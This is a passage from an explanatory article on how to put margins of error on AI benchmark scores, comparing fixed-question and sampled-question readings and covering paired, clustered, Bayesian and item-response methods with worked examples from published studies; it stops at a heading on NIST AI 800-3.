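Whether the questions are treated as fixed or as a sample often matters less for a comparison than for a single score, because similar models tend to get the same questions wrong. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that the standard error of a difference due to the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error due to run-to-run variation. With one run per question, allowing for new questions would then widen the confidence interval by less than 12%. For two training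 runs that started from the same model, the ratio was about one sixth, and the interval would widen by less than 2%. These percentages would grow with more runs per question, because extra runs reduce only the run-to-run part of the error.

Item banks are different because the evaluator draws questions at random. An organisation with 12,000 questions and hundreds of model variants can't practically put every question to every model. Wu and colleagues randomly select a limited number of questions with known probabilities and estimate the model's accuracy over the whole bank. All the randomness in their coverage guarantee comes from that selection. Their intended users include laboratories that monitor successive versions of a model, leaderboard services and safety teams. By using past results to pick informative questions, Wu and colleagues matched the precision of uniform sampling with as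 few as a fifth as many questions.

In the textbook version of this problem, the evaluator draws n of the N questions without repeats, which multiplies the usual variance by about 1 − n/N. A model that gets 70% on 1,000 of a benchmark's 12,000 questions has a margin of error of 2.7 points. If it answers all 12,000, the margin is zero because no questions are left out.

### Estimating the noise from repeated runs

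When the model answers every question, the only quantity left to estimate is the within-question variance W. If a share p̂ᵢ of the R runs on question i were correct, the estimate for that question is

ŵᵢ = R/(R − 1) × p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)

Ŵ is the average of ŵᵢ over the questions. The standard error is √(Ŵ/(NR)), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. With two runs, ŵᵢ is one half if the runs disagree on question i and zero if they agree, so Ŵ is half the rate of disagreement. In the 200-question example, two runs would disagree on about 24 questions, half of the 48 coin-toss questions. That gives Ŵ = 0.06 and a margin of 2.4 points.

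Some evaluators ignore the individual questions and take the standard deviation of the R overall scores. This estimates the same quantity but wastes most of the data. With five runs of the 200 questions, a variance estimated from the five overall scores would typically be off by about 70%, against about 5% for the question-by-question estimate. In a simulation that Wang describes, with five runs of 100 coin-toss questions, the estimate from overall scores has about 500 times the variance of the question-by-question estimate. The question-by-question method requires the runs on different questions to be independent. They are not independent if each "run" is a retrained copy of the model, since one unlucky training run can affect every answer.

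With one run per question, the formula divides by zero, so it can't estimate W. But W can't exceed F(1 − F), so the pooled margin of 6.4 points is still wide enough for the fixed benchmark, though it may be far wider than necessary.

Single runs are still common. Version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations into a composite score. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, five of them use three or five runs per question, and the other four, which carry 45% of the weight, use one.

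Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, estimate the same quantity with a Bayesian method. They give the success probability on each question a uniform prior, update it with the results of that question's runs, and average over only the questions in the test. The remaining uncertainty comes only from the finite number of runs and would vanish with unlimited runs. The resulting estimates rank models exactly as their plain averages do.

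The posterior can give a misleading interval for the score, though. In the 200-question example, with five runs per question and a true accuracy of 70%, the interval would be about 64% plus or minus 2 points, which excludes the true value. Two hundred separate uniform priors together act as a strong prior that the average is close to 50%, and five runs per question are too few to outweigh it. Hariri and colleagues also show how to convert the result back to the plain average, which removes this bias.

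They also show that a small fixed test can need many runs. They ran 11 models up to 80 times on each problem from several mathematics contests. On the 2025 problems from one contest, HMMT, the models' ranking took an average of about 44 runs per problem to settle into the 80-run ranking.

### A complete set of results

*LLM4SCREENLIT* claims that a fully classified set of abstracts leaves no sampling error. This is right about one quantity, the share of abstracts that the model classified correctly in that run, which can be counted exactly and needs no interval. But if the model would classify some abstracts differently in another run, that share can still differ from F. *LLM4SCREENLIT* partly allows for this by recommending repeated prompts to measure a model's inconsistency. It also keeps intervals for comparing models across several reviews, and for deciding from a random subset of abstracts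 whether a model should screen the rest.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers either. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs by coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run used, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. If the tasks in a run are independent, that standard deviation implies a within-question variance of at least 0.11, nearly twice the figure in the 200-question example. Agents take many steps, so a small early difference can probably change much of what follows.

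Even if a model's answers never vary, its score has a margin of error of zero only for one way of running the test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) counts prompts, judges and scoring methods among the sources of error that evaluators usually leave out. Someone who treats the questions as fixed still has to decide whether to treat these as fixed too.

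### Sixteen models on 99 problems

The LeetCode study shows how much the two readings can differ. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models from five providers, mostly at a temperature of 0.3, and LeetCode's judge accepted or rejected every program. They dropped one of the 100 problems because a model returned no response to it.

For a typical model that passes half the time, the pooled margin would be 4.4 points. They found that the margin is about half as large for these 99 problems and about twice as large for new ones, which would make it about 2.2 points and about 9 points.

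Zhou and colleagues then ranked the models and tested each of the 15 adjacent pairs under the population reading, by redrawing both problems and runs. Twelve pairs were unresolved at the 95% level, including those among the top three. Between GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, one model came out ahead in only 57% of the redraws. These results concern new problems and don't show that the models tied on the 99 problems in the test set. On the fixed reading, two models scoring near 50% would be distinguishable with a gap of just over 3 points.

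Running the models more times could do little to settle such comparisons for new problems. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed a single model's interval by at most 2% to 23%, depending on the model. After five runs, run-to-run noise made up only 6.4% of the median model's score variance.

When new problems are expensive, some repetition still pays. If a new verified problem costs c_p and a run costs c_g, the number of runs per problem that gives the most precise population estimate for a fixed budget is

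R* = √(W c_p/(B c_g))

On this benchmark, repeating runs becomes worthwhile when a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs per problem are optimal when it costs about 88 times as much. Zhou and colleagues think the better reason to repeat runs is to estimate W and B separately.

The small maximum benefit from repeated runs may be specific to benchmarks like this one, run at low temperatures, where models pass or fail most problems every time. The figures from Bjarnason and colleagues suggest that repeated runs help more with agents. With W at 0.11 or more and a total variance of at most 0.25, unlimited runs would cut the variance of an agent's single-run score by a factor of at least 1.8, compared with at most 1.71 for the LeetCode models.

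### Ye's confidence regions

Average accuracy is the easiest feature of a fixed benchmark to estimate. Evaluators may also want to know what share of the problems a model solves at least half the time, or what share it would solve at least once in 1,000 attempts. Ye constructs intervals for features like these, treating the model's success probability on each of the benchmark's N problems as fixed but unknown. The target is the distribution of those N probabilities.

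The method starts from tail shares. For each k from 1 to R, the tail share is the proportion of problems that the model solved in at least k of its R runs. Each problem's success probability determines Pₖ, the probability that the model solves it in at least k runs. If the problems are fixed, the variance of the tail share is the average of Pₖ(1 − Pₖ) over the problems, divided by the number of problems, N. A method that treats the problems as fresh draws instead uses q(1 − q)/N, where q is the average of Pₖ. This variance is larger because it includes the variation of Pₖ across problems, and the gap is widest when the model solves most problems nearly always or nearly never. On a distribution that Ye fitted to real model answers, with 128 runs per problem, the fixed-problem variance was typically 6% of the fresh-draw variance. The standard deviation was therefore about a quarter as large,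 which is why calibrating to fixed probabilities can narrow the intervals.

Ye then tests every possible distribution of success probabilities. A candidate survives if each observed tail share is close enough to its expected value under that candidate. The permitted distance is

√(2LV/N) + L/(3N), with L = log(2K/α)

where V is the average of Pₖ(1 − Pₖ) under the same candidate, K is the number of tail shares in the test, and α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. The interval for any feature runs from its smallest to its largest value among the surviving candidates.

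The method keeps the true distribution with probability at least 95%, for any success probabilities and any number of problems or runs. When it does, the intervals for all features simultaneously contain their true values, so an evaluator can choose the features after seeing the data. The proof requires independent runs but no assumption about where the problems came from.

The usual alternative is a bootstrap that redraws the problems and treats the observed success rates as the true ones. It fell short of 95% coverage in 41 of 135 simulated settings, mostly those with 32 runs per problem. The quantity being estimated was roughly the share of problems that a model has any realistic chance of solving, and observed success rates give a biased estimate of that share. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem fails all 32 runs 72% of the time, and the bootstrap then treats its chance as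 zero. Every redraw has the same bias, so redrawing the problems can't remove it. Average accuracy doesn't have this bias, so the 41 failures aren't evidence against bootstrapping it.

The guarantee makes the new region wider. Before the main comparisons, Ye set a rule that the region would count as narrower than another method's only if the median ratio of their widths was 0.90 or less at both 128 and 512 runs. The region met this rule against a simpler band with the same guarantee, but not against AMARI, a method by Ignatiadis and Wager that handles one feature at a time and has only approximate coverage. The median ratio to AMARI was 1.31 at 32 runs, 0.98 at 128 and 0.63 at 512. On stored answers from real models, the region was typically 41% wider than AMARI at 32 runs and 29% wider at 128. A chi-squared method also gave narrower intervals in 7 of the 135 settings. Part of the extra width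 arises because the test is too conservative, rejecting the true distribution in at most 0.2% of simulated draws when the method allowed 5%.

Ye compared a model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, using 128 answers to each of 1,060 mathematics problems. The method found that the share of problems solved at least half the time was between 1.5 and 15.6 percentage points higher for the further-trained version. AMARI could not establish a difference, because its interval included zero. But few evaluators run a benchmark 128 times. Artificial Analysis makes at most five runs per question in its index, well below the range in which the method has an advantage.

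### Claims about other tasks

The main objection to the fixed reading is that hardly anyone cares about a benchmark's particular questions. Wang argues that on most benchmarks people want to know the underlying ability, and Miller's population framework starts from the same idea. Wang makes exceptions for a driving test whose questions are public and for important open problems. If a model settled whether P equals NP, the result would matter even though it was only one question. Ye also concedes part of the objection, because whether reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve is usually a question about a wider population of tasks.

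The two readings are also easy to confuse. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) concentrates on the number of runs because benchmark data is "typically fixed", but its interval is for the mean of a wider distribution of difficulty. An evaluator who can't obtain more questions may still want to know how a model would do on other questions.

Defenders of the fixed reading can reply that a score alone doesn't support a claim about other tasks. A score of 70% on 200 olympiad problems is no evidence about tax returns without some reason to connect the two, and a wider error bar doesn't provide that reason. Widening it from ±1.5 to ±5.6 points accounts for chance in drawing the questions from an imagined source of very similar ones, but not for the difference between that source and the work a reader has in mind. On this view, it is more honest to report 70 ± 1.5 for these questions and to argue separately,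 from how the questions were chosen or from results elsewhere, that the model would do about as well on others.

That reply is right about what an error bar can do, but it relies on readers heeding the label, and most will take the score as a measure of ability anyway.

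## The case for treating the questions as a sample

The opposing view is that readers are right to treat a score as a measure of ability, because evaluators run the test to measure ability. Another 200 questions of the same kind would have served the evaluator equally well and produced a somewhat different score, so the margin of error should account for the choice of questions.

One model can outscore another on every run of a benchmark only because of luck in the training data. Wang imagines two models that have each memorised about half of a 100-question benchmark, chosen at random, and can answer nothing else. If one has memorised five more questions than the other, it will score five points higher every time, though its only advantage is in recalling those 100 questions.

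Most recent work that treats the questions as a sample starts from a paper by Miller, which Anthropic published in November 2024. Anthropic's summary of the paper, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), argues that conclusions reached this way should generally still hold on a new benchmark with the same spread of difficulty.

### Miller's standard error

Write sᵢ for the model's average result over its runs on question i, and s̄ for its overall score. The standard error is

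SE = √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (N(N − 1)) )

and the central limit theorem justifies a 95% margin of 1.96 SE, provided the benchmark isn't too small. The values of sᵢ differ partly because some questions are harder and partly because runs vary, so the formula estimates (B + W/R)/N without having to separate the two variances. It works even with one run per question, which the fixed-benchmark margin does not. In the 200-question example it gives the 5.6-point margin.

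Other researchers had already put intervals on benchmark scores. Five months earlier, in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared several kinds of variation on 13 benchmarks, using more than 280 models and training checkpoints. They trained ten models that differed only in their random starting weights. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, the ten scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, averaged over the course of training, while the ordinary standard error was about 2.0 points. The 1.1-point figure leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of questions, because all ten models were tested on the same ones.

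Miller's standard error is now the default in some evaluation software. *Scoring Metrics*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework Inspect, lists it among the metrics that scorers typically include. Inspect averages repeated runs of a question before it calculates the metrics, so an evaluator who keeps the default settings gets the population error bar even if she hasn't considered which one she wants. But only 16% of 445 benchmark papers included any statistical test, according to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*.

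### Two models on the same questions

If two developers publish scores with standard errors SE₁ and SE₂, a reader can give the difference a standard error of √(SE₁² + SE₂²). This is too large when both models answered the same questions. A hard set of questions lowers both scores, and much of that shared bad luck cancels in the difference. Miller therefore recommends taking the difference dᵢ between the two models' results on each question and applying the earlier formula to those differences:

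SE(paired) = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (N(N − 1)) )

Suppose two models each answer 200 questions once, with these results.

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 119 | 21 |
| First model wrong | 7 | 53 |

On a 200-question test, the first model scores 70% and the second 63%. Their standard errors are 3.2 and 3.4 points, which combine to 4.7 in an unpaired calculation. The 95% margin for the difference is then 9.2 points, so the 7-point lead could easily be luck. The paired calculation uses dᵢ, the first model's score on question i minus the second's, which is 1 on 21 questions, −1 on 7 and 0 on the other 172. The variance of these differences is 28/200 − 0.07², or 0.135, which gives a standard error of 2.6 points and a margin of 5.1. The interval for the first model's lead is therefore 1.9 to 12.1 points, which excludes zero.

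The whole gain comes from the correlation r between the two models' results:

SE(paired) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r SE₁ SE₂)

In the table, r is 0.70. If the models had missed the same questions less often, and r had been 0.3, the margin would have been 7.7 points and the same lead would have been inconclusive. Anthropic found correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks, so pairing nearly always helps, though how much depends on which two models are compared.

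The same reasoning shows how many questions a comparison needs. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ, Miller's formula is

N = 7.85 × (B_d + W₁/R₁ + W₂/R₂)/δ²

where B_d is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the models' success probabilities. In his example the scores contain no run-to-run noise, are uniform between 0 and 1, and have a correlation of 0.5 between models. He finds that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. There is a slip in the arithmetic. He uses 1/9 for B_d, but it should be 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24, which is 1/12, and the answer is then 727. Noise-free scores are rare, however. With one run per question and a within-question variance of 1/6 for each model, the requirement rises to about 3,600, so 1,000 is on the low side for most comparisons.

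Leaderboards often rank models whose scores are too close for the benchmark to separate reliably. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) counts a gap between two models as resolved if the benchmark is large enough to detect a gap of that size 80% of the time. That requires a lead of about 2.8 paired standard errors, which is stricter than the usual 1.96. Of 40 pairs of models on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 were unresolved. So were 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with 12,032 questions. An unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is a paired one.

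Kotawala also argues that if the questions are not a sample from a wider population, the gap between two models on those questions is a fixed quantity and no statistical test is needed. That is true only if each model gives the same answers every time it is run.

### How much of the noise comes from the questions

Wang applied the paired analysis to every pair of models on each of many benchmarks, using millions of individual results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. The December 2025 paper gives the most detail on MATH500, SWE-bench Verified, HumanEval, and CRUXEval, which tests reasoning about code. Each model answered each MATH500 question about 1,000 times.

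The first finding is that the noise in a comparison is predictable. With one run per question, the standard error of the difference between two models is usually close to the standard error of one model's score:

SE(difference) ≈ √(p(1 − p)/N)

where p is the accuracy. For two models of equal accuracy, this is what the correlation formula gives when r is 0.5, the middle of the range that Anthropic reports. A reader can therefore judge a published gap without seeing the answers to individual questions. In the worked example the rule gives a margin of 6.4 points, against 5.1 from the full data. It is less reliable when models are close to guessing on a multiple-choice test, because their right answers then coincide mostly by chance and the noise is nearer the unpaired figure.

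Wang's second finding is that run-to-run variation typically adds more uncertainty to a comparison than the choice of questions does, as it does on MATH500. Results that Wang posted online in February 2026, for 150 models on two sets of software faults, show how single scores differ. The table gives standard errors in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Questions | One model: total | One model: from questions | Difference: total | Difference: from questions |
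|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

Running each SWE-bench Verified task ten times instead of once would reduce the 95% margin for one model's score only from 4.3 points to 3.6, but it would reduce the margin for the difference between two models from 3.7 points to about 1.2. Repeated runs can therefore be worthwhile even when the questions are treated as a sample, if the aim is to compare similar models. On HumanEval, Wang estimates that two models scoring about 50% must differ by 12 points to be distinguishable without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging over many runs.

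This seems to conflict with the LeetCode study, where Zhou and colleagues could not separate most neighbouring models on new problems and more runs were unlikely to help much. Temperature probably explains part of the difference. On CRUXEval, Wang found that most of the noise came from variation between runs at a temperature of 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, with about the same total. The LeetCode models mostly ran at 0.3. The result also depends on which models are compared. Nearly the same questions are hard for two versions from the same training run, but that may not be true of models from different companies, so the 0.22 in the table may not apply to an arbitrary pair.

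Averaging also makes results harder to interpret, because almost any consistent difference becomes statistically significant with enough runs. Wang gives the example of two models that answer each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly 60% and 61% of the time. Enough runs would establish the gap, but both models would score 100% if they answered by majority vote over many attempts. The measurements also cover only benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong. They treat the questions as independent, though Wang notes that the tasks in SWE-bench come in clusters.

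### Questions that share a source

Reading tests often have several questions about the same passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten questions on one passage carry less information about reading ability than one question on each of ten passages. Miller handles this with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. For each cluster c, add up the deviations of its questions from the overall score to get D_c. Then

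SE(clustered) = (1/N) √( Σ D_c² )

If the results within a cluster are unrelated, their deviations partly cancel, and the formula agrees on average with the ordinary one. If the results tend to rise and fall together, the deviations add up, and squaring their sum gives a larger standard error.

Miller calculated the standard error both ways for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 95% margin of error rose from 0.9 to 2.6 points. DROP therefore gives only about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions would. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

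Accounting for substantial overlap between questions can widen the intervals only moderately. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which tests how well models propose research ideas, uses 1,200 pairwise comparisons in 200 groups of six. The comparisons in each group share the same background literature and the same four proposals. Resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, and the ranking of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

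Clustered standard errors need a reasonable number of clusters, and evaluators who test on a small subset to save money may have too few. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the consequences on GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates. Each simulated evaluation used 100 problems with the same mix of difficulty, and only the number of templates changed. The target was the model's score on the whole pool of problems. Qiu could calculate this score, and so could check the coverage of each interval directly.

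| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The table covers draws from all the templates. On the templates that Qiu kept apart to test the correction described below, the ordinary interval's coverage fell from 99% to 54%. The interval stayed about 13.5 points wide because its formula assumes independent problems and does not account for shared templates. The 99% in the table's first row is too high because each draw used much of the pool without repeats, which makes the score vary less than the formula assumes. Resampling whole templates helps, but ten templates give a poor estimate of how much templates differ in general.

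Qiu's remedy is to get that information from a pilot, meaning results on other problems from the same kind of source. The pilot yields an estimate of the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variance in results that lies between sources and not within them. With V problems per source, the evaluator multiplies the ordinary margin by

√(1 + (V − 1)ρ)

In the GSM-Symbolic pilot, the correlation between variants of one template (ρ) was 0.74, so the variants were close to repeats of the same question. With ten variants per template, this multiplies the ordinary standard error by 2.77, from about 3.4 points to 9.4, which is close to the measured spread of 9.2. A hundred such problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. The widened intervals covered the pool score 93% to 98% of the time on the concentrated designs. If the evaluator can use only 20 templates, going from five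 to ten variants of each reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

A pilot isn't worth running for a single small evaluation. Qiu's pilot needed 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for the evaluation itself. On SWE-bench Verified, though, earlier submissions can serve as the pilot, so no new model calls are needed. Its 500 tasks come from 12 software repositories. Although ρ was only about 0.04, an ordinary interval computed from 40 tasks in one repository had just 83% coverage. Resampling repositories gave zero coverage because there was only one to resample. Widening the interval using ρ from ten earlier submissions restored coverage to between 94% and 95%.

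The correction failed for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10, perhaps because a small pilot gives a poor estimate of how much that measure varies between templates. The GSM-Symbolic results also come from one small mathematics model, and Qiu warns that ρ depends on both the model and the benchmark, so one model's value may not apply to another.

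An evaluator also has to decide which groups count as clusters. Anthropic advises clustering on the unit of randomisation, such as the passage. When Kotawala clustered MMLU-Pro by its 14 subjects, the number of unresolved neighbouring pairs rose from 4 to 6 out of 9. Six is the right count if the 14 subjects stand for a wider set that the benchmark might have covered. If the target is accuracy on those 14 subjects, a new version would contain the same subjects, so the differences between them aren't sampling error.

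Qiu shows how easy this is to get wrong. On MATH-500, scores varied widely when all the problems came from 12 of 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, and the cluster correction raised coverage from 58% to 95%. But the ordinary interval had 99% coverage when the mix of subjects and difficulties was held constant, so the correction had accounted for the changing mix, not any shared source. Subjects still matter to readers who want to know which model is best, and Neuhof and Benjamini's *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* finds that rankings on the original MMLU vary substantially from subject to subject. Whether that variation belongs in the margin of error depends on the population the evaluator has in mind.

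### Is the population imaginary?

The obvious objection, from which the case for fixed questions starts, is that for most benchmarks nobody drew the questions from any population.

One reply is to admit the idealisation, as Miller and Zhou and colleagues do, and defend it as useful. Anyone who relies on the score needs to know whether the result would hold if equally good questions replaced these, and the calculation addresses that. The earlier complaint that a margin of 5.6 points leaves out the distance between olympiad problems and tax returns is then no reason to prefer 1.5. If a lead might disappear on a fresh set of olympiad problems, nobody should count on it for tax returns, so the population margin works as a rough minimum. This is probably the best general defence, but it only works if the questions resemble independent draws from some population of questions. For a benchmark whose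 creators picked questions because current models failed them, it is hard to say what an equally good replacement would be.

Some benchmarks have an identifiable source of questions. GSM-Symbolic's templates can produce new variants, and LeetCode keeps publishing problems, so a sceptic can test the interval on questions that were not in the original set. Qiu's coverage figures are one such check. They apply only to questions from the same source, though, and all 250 GSM-Symbolic templates come from 100 questions in an older benchmark.

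The objection does not apply when the evaluator draws the questions at random. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tests language models on a sample from a larger dataset and reports the error from that sampling separately from the spread between five runs. Which of the two is larger varies. The sampling error can remain above zero even when a model's predictions do not vary within any of the groups sampled, because its predictions might have differed on the cases left out. The population, like an item bank, is a finite set that exists, so someone who treats benchmarks as fixed would accept the same interval.

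## Modelling the questions with Bayesian and mixed-effects methods

Random sampling allows results on a benchmark's questions to be generalized to questions outside it. Most benchmarks lack random sampling, so Bayesian statisticians generalize with a statistical model instead. They condition on everything observed, including which questions the benchmark contains and how the AI model answered them. This doesn't commit them to the fixed-benchmark margin, because they also treat the AI model's success probability on an unseen question as an unknown with a probability distribution. An explicit assumption about how questions vary lets them use the observed answers to update that distribution. The answers affect it only through their likelihood, as the likelihood principle requires.

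### One posterior for both targets

A simple statistical model of this kind has two levels. On question i, the number of right answers in R runs follows a binomial distribution with success probability pᵢ. The N success probabilities in turn come from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, with mean μ and concentration κ. If κ is large, every question has a success probability close to μ. If κ is below 1, the probabilities pile up near 0 and 1. The between-question variance is

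B = μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)

The analyst chooses priors for μ and κ, then updates μ, κ and the N questions' success probabilities together. Each draw from the posterior contains a value for all of these. The average of the N probabilities in a draw is a value for fixed-benchmark accuracy, and the draw's μ is a value for population accuracy. To predict performance on a new question, the analyst uses the draw's μ and κ to generate one more success probability.

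In the 200-question example, κ would be about 0.4. If the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, the 95% margin is about 1.5 points for fixed-benchmark accuracy and 5.5 points for population accuracy, close to the frequentist margins of 1.5 and 5.6. The margin for the score on a fresh set of 200 questions is about 7.8 points, because the new set adds its own random variation. One calculation provides all three margins, but the analyst still has to say which quantity a published margin refers to.

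The two-level model also avoids the bias towards 50% that came from giving each question its own uniform prior. It uses the 200 questions to estimate how widely success probabilities vary, so the estimate stays close to 70%.

### Eighteen right out of twenty

Suppose an AI model answers each of 20 questions once and gets 18 right, and the analyst's prior for population accuracy is uniform between 0 and 1. The posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 19 and 3, as if the analyst had added one right answer and one wrong answer to the data. Its mean is 86.4%, and the 95% credible interval runs from 69.6% to 97.0%. The usual central-limit interval is 90% plus or minus 13.1 points, which runs from 76.9% to an impossible 103.1%.

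Another analyst might know that earlier versions of the same AI model scored about 70% on similar questions. If she gives that knowledge the weight of ten questions, seven right and three wrong, her posterior mean is 83.3% and her interval is 68.3% to 94.2%. The two intervals overlap heavily, but the probability that accuracy exceeds 90% falls from 35% to 16%, which could change a decision based on a 90% threshold. With 180 right out of 200, the posterior means would be only 0.6 percentage points apart.

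### How small-benchmark intervals perform

Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks to measure how often such intervals contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies from a uniform distribution and, for each one, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Each experiment therefore used 80,000 datasets, and they repeated the experiments with five random seeds.

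Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% central-limit intervals covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Some of these misses occur because a score of 0% or 100% gives an estimated standard error of zero, which shrinks the interval to a single point. If true accuracy is uniformly distributed, the probability of such a score on N questions is 2/(N + 1). This is 50% for 3 questions and about 2% for 100, so collapsed intervals account for about 2 of the 7.5 percentage points of misses at 100 questions. Intervals also collapsed on real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics contest.

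Bootstrap intervals also did badly. The Bayesian interval with a uniform prior did well, and so did the Wilson interval, a frequentist method that calculates the standard error at each candidate accuracy instead of at the observed score. For 18 correct answers out of 20, the Wilson interval is 69.9% to 97.2%, almost the same as the Bayesian interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval, another frequentist method, guarantees its stated coverage but is wider than necessary. For a single score on independent questions, the problem is the normal approximation, which both Bayesian and frequentist methods can avoid.

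Bowyer and colleagues found that Bayesian methods had a larger advantage in more complicated cases. For clustered questions, they gave each cluster its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall accuracy. Only a Bayesian analysis with this structure produced intervals with the right coverage for every number of questions. With clustered standard errors, coverage was too low when there were few questions.

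To compare two AI models on the same questions, they represented each answer by a hidden score that is positive when the answer is right, and allowed the two models' scores to be correlated. The Bayesian analysis estimates this correlation together with both accuracies. On small test sets, all the non-Bayesian intervals had poor coverage. A Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that one model is better. In the earlier paired example, the first model alone was right on 21 questions and the second alone on 7. A uniform prior over the four cells of that table gives a 99.6% probability that the first model has the higher population accuracy.

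The design of the main experiments guaranteed some of this success, though. If a simulation draws the truth from the same prior that the analysis uses, 95% credible intervals must cover it 95% of the time on average, whatever the prior is. Tests in which the two differ are more informative. Bowyer and colleagues kept the uniform prior in the analysis but simulated accuracies that were concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%, or were fixed. The Bayesian intervals could then be too wide on small benchmarks, but their coverage generally didn't fall below that of the central-limit intervals. The evidence on clustered questions is weaker, because even the tests with fixed accuracies drew the strength of the clustering from the distribution that the analysis assumed.

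### Ability and difficulty

When many AI models have answered the same questions, an analyst can also estimate how hard each question is. The Rasch model, which comes from research on human exams, does this with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For AI model i and question j,

log-odds(pᵢⱼ) = aᵢ − dⱼ

where aᵢ is the model's ability and dⱼ is the question's difficulty. An AI model with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. To turn ability into fixed-benchmark accuracy, the analyst averages these probabilities over the benchmark's questions. For population accuracy, she averages over the estimated distribution of difficulty.

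A common extension multiplies the right-hand side by a discrimination parameter, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted this version to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. Many of the questions with low discrimination had wrong answer labels. They also found that fitting each benchmark separately worked better than using a single ability scale for all six.

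*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, adds levels for groups of questions. It uses partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the average of related groups, and moves it further when the group has fewer results. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated accuracies of 47% and 84%. The plain average over all these questions is about 78%, but HiBayES puts overall performance midway between the two domains.

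The 78% describes these particular questions, while the midpoint describes a wider set of domains, such as coding and reasoning. But two domains give very little information about how much domains vary, so the uncertainty depends heavily on the prior. Under Luettgau and colleagues' prior, two domains would typically differ by about 0.1 in log-odds, but the two they measured differ by 1.8.

They also propose calling two AI models equivalent if one's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. This is a poor rule because an AI model tested on only five questions has an interval wide enough to contain those of many better-tested models.

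Their results on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, are more convincing. They ran four AI models, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, and collected 11,650 results. On most tasks, the agents either passed every time or failed every time. A beta-binomial model fitted these results better than a binomial one. Instead of fixing a success probability p from ability and difficulty, it draws one from a beta distribution around p. The variance of the number of successes in R runs is then

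R p(1 − p) × (1 + (R − 1)/(κ + 1))

The last factor is close to 1 when κ is large. With five runs and κ = 0.4, it is 3.9. This is the same correction used for questions that share a template, with 1/(κ + 1) as the intraclass correlation.

Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, add a single κ to the Rasch model. The extended model fitted much better on both AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. It hardly changed the ranking of the agents (the rank correlation was at least 0.995), but it showed that standard approaches substantially understate uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI systems can rediscover real security flaws, also found a much better fit with the beta-binomial version, but no detectable improvement from adding discrimination parameters.

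The extra variation could have two causes. An agent may be persistently better or worse at a task than its ability and the task's difficulty imply, or the runs in one batch may share a temporary fault such as a broken tool. These can't be told apart using counts from a single batch. A temporary fault adds noise to a fixed-benchmark score, but a persistent strength or weakness doesn't. Both make performance on new tasks harder to predict, so how much the standard approaches understate uncertainty depends partly on the target.

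### NIST AI 800-3

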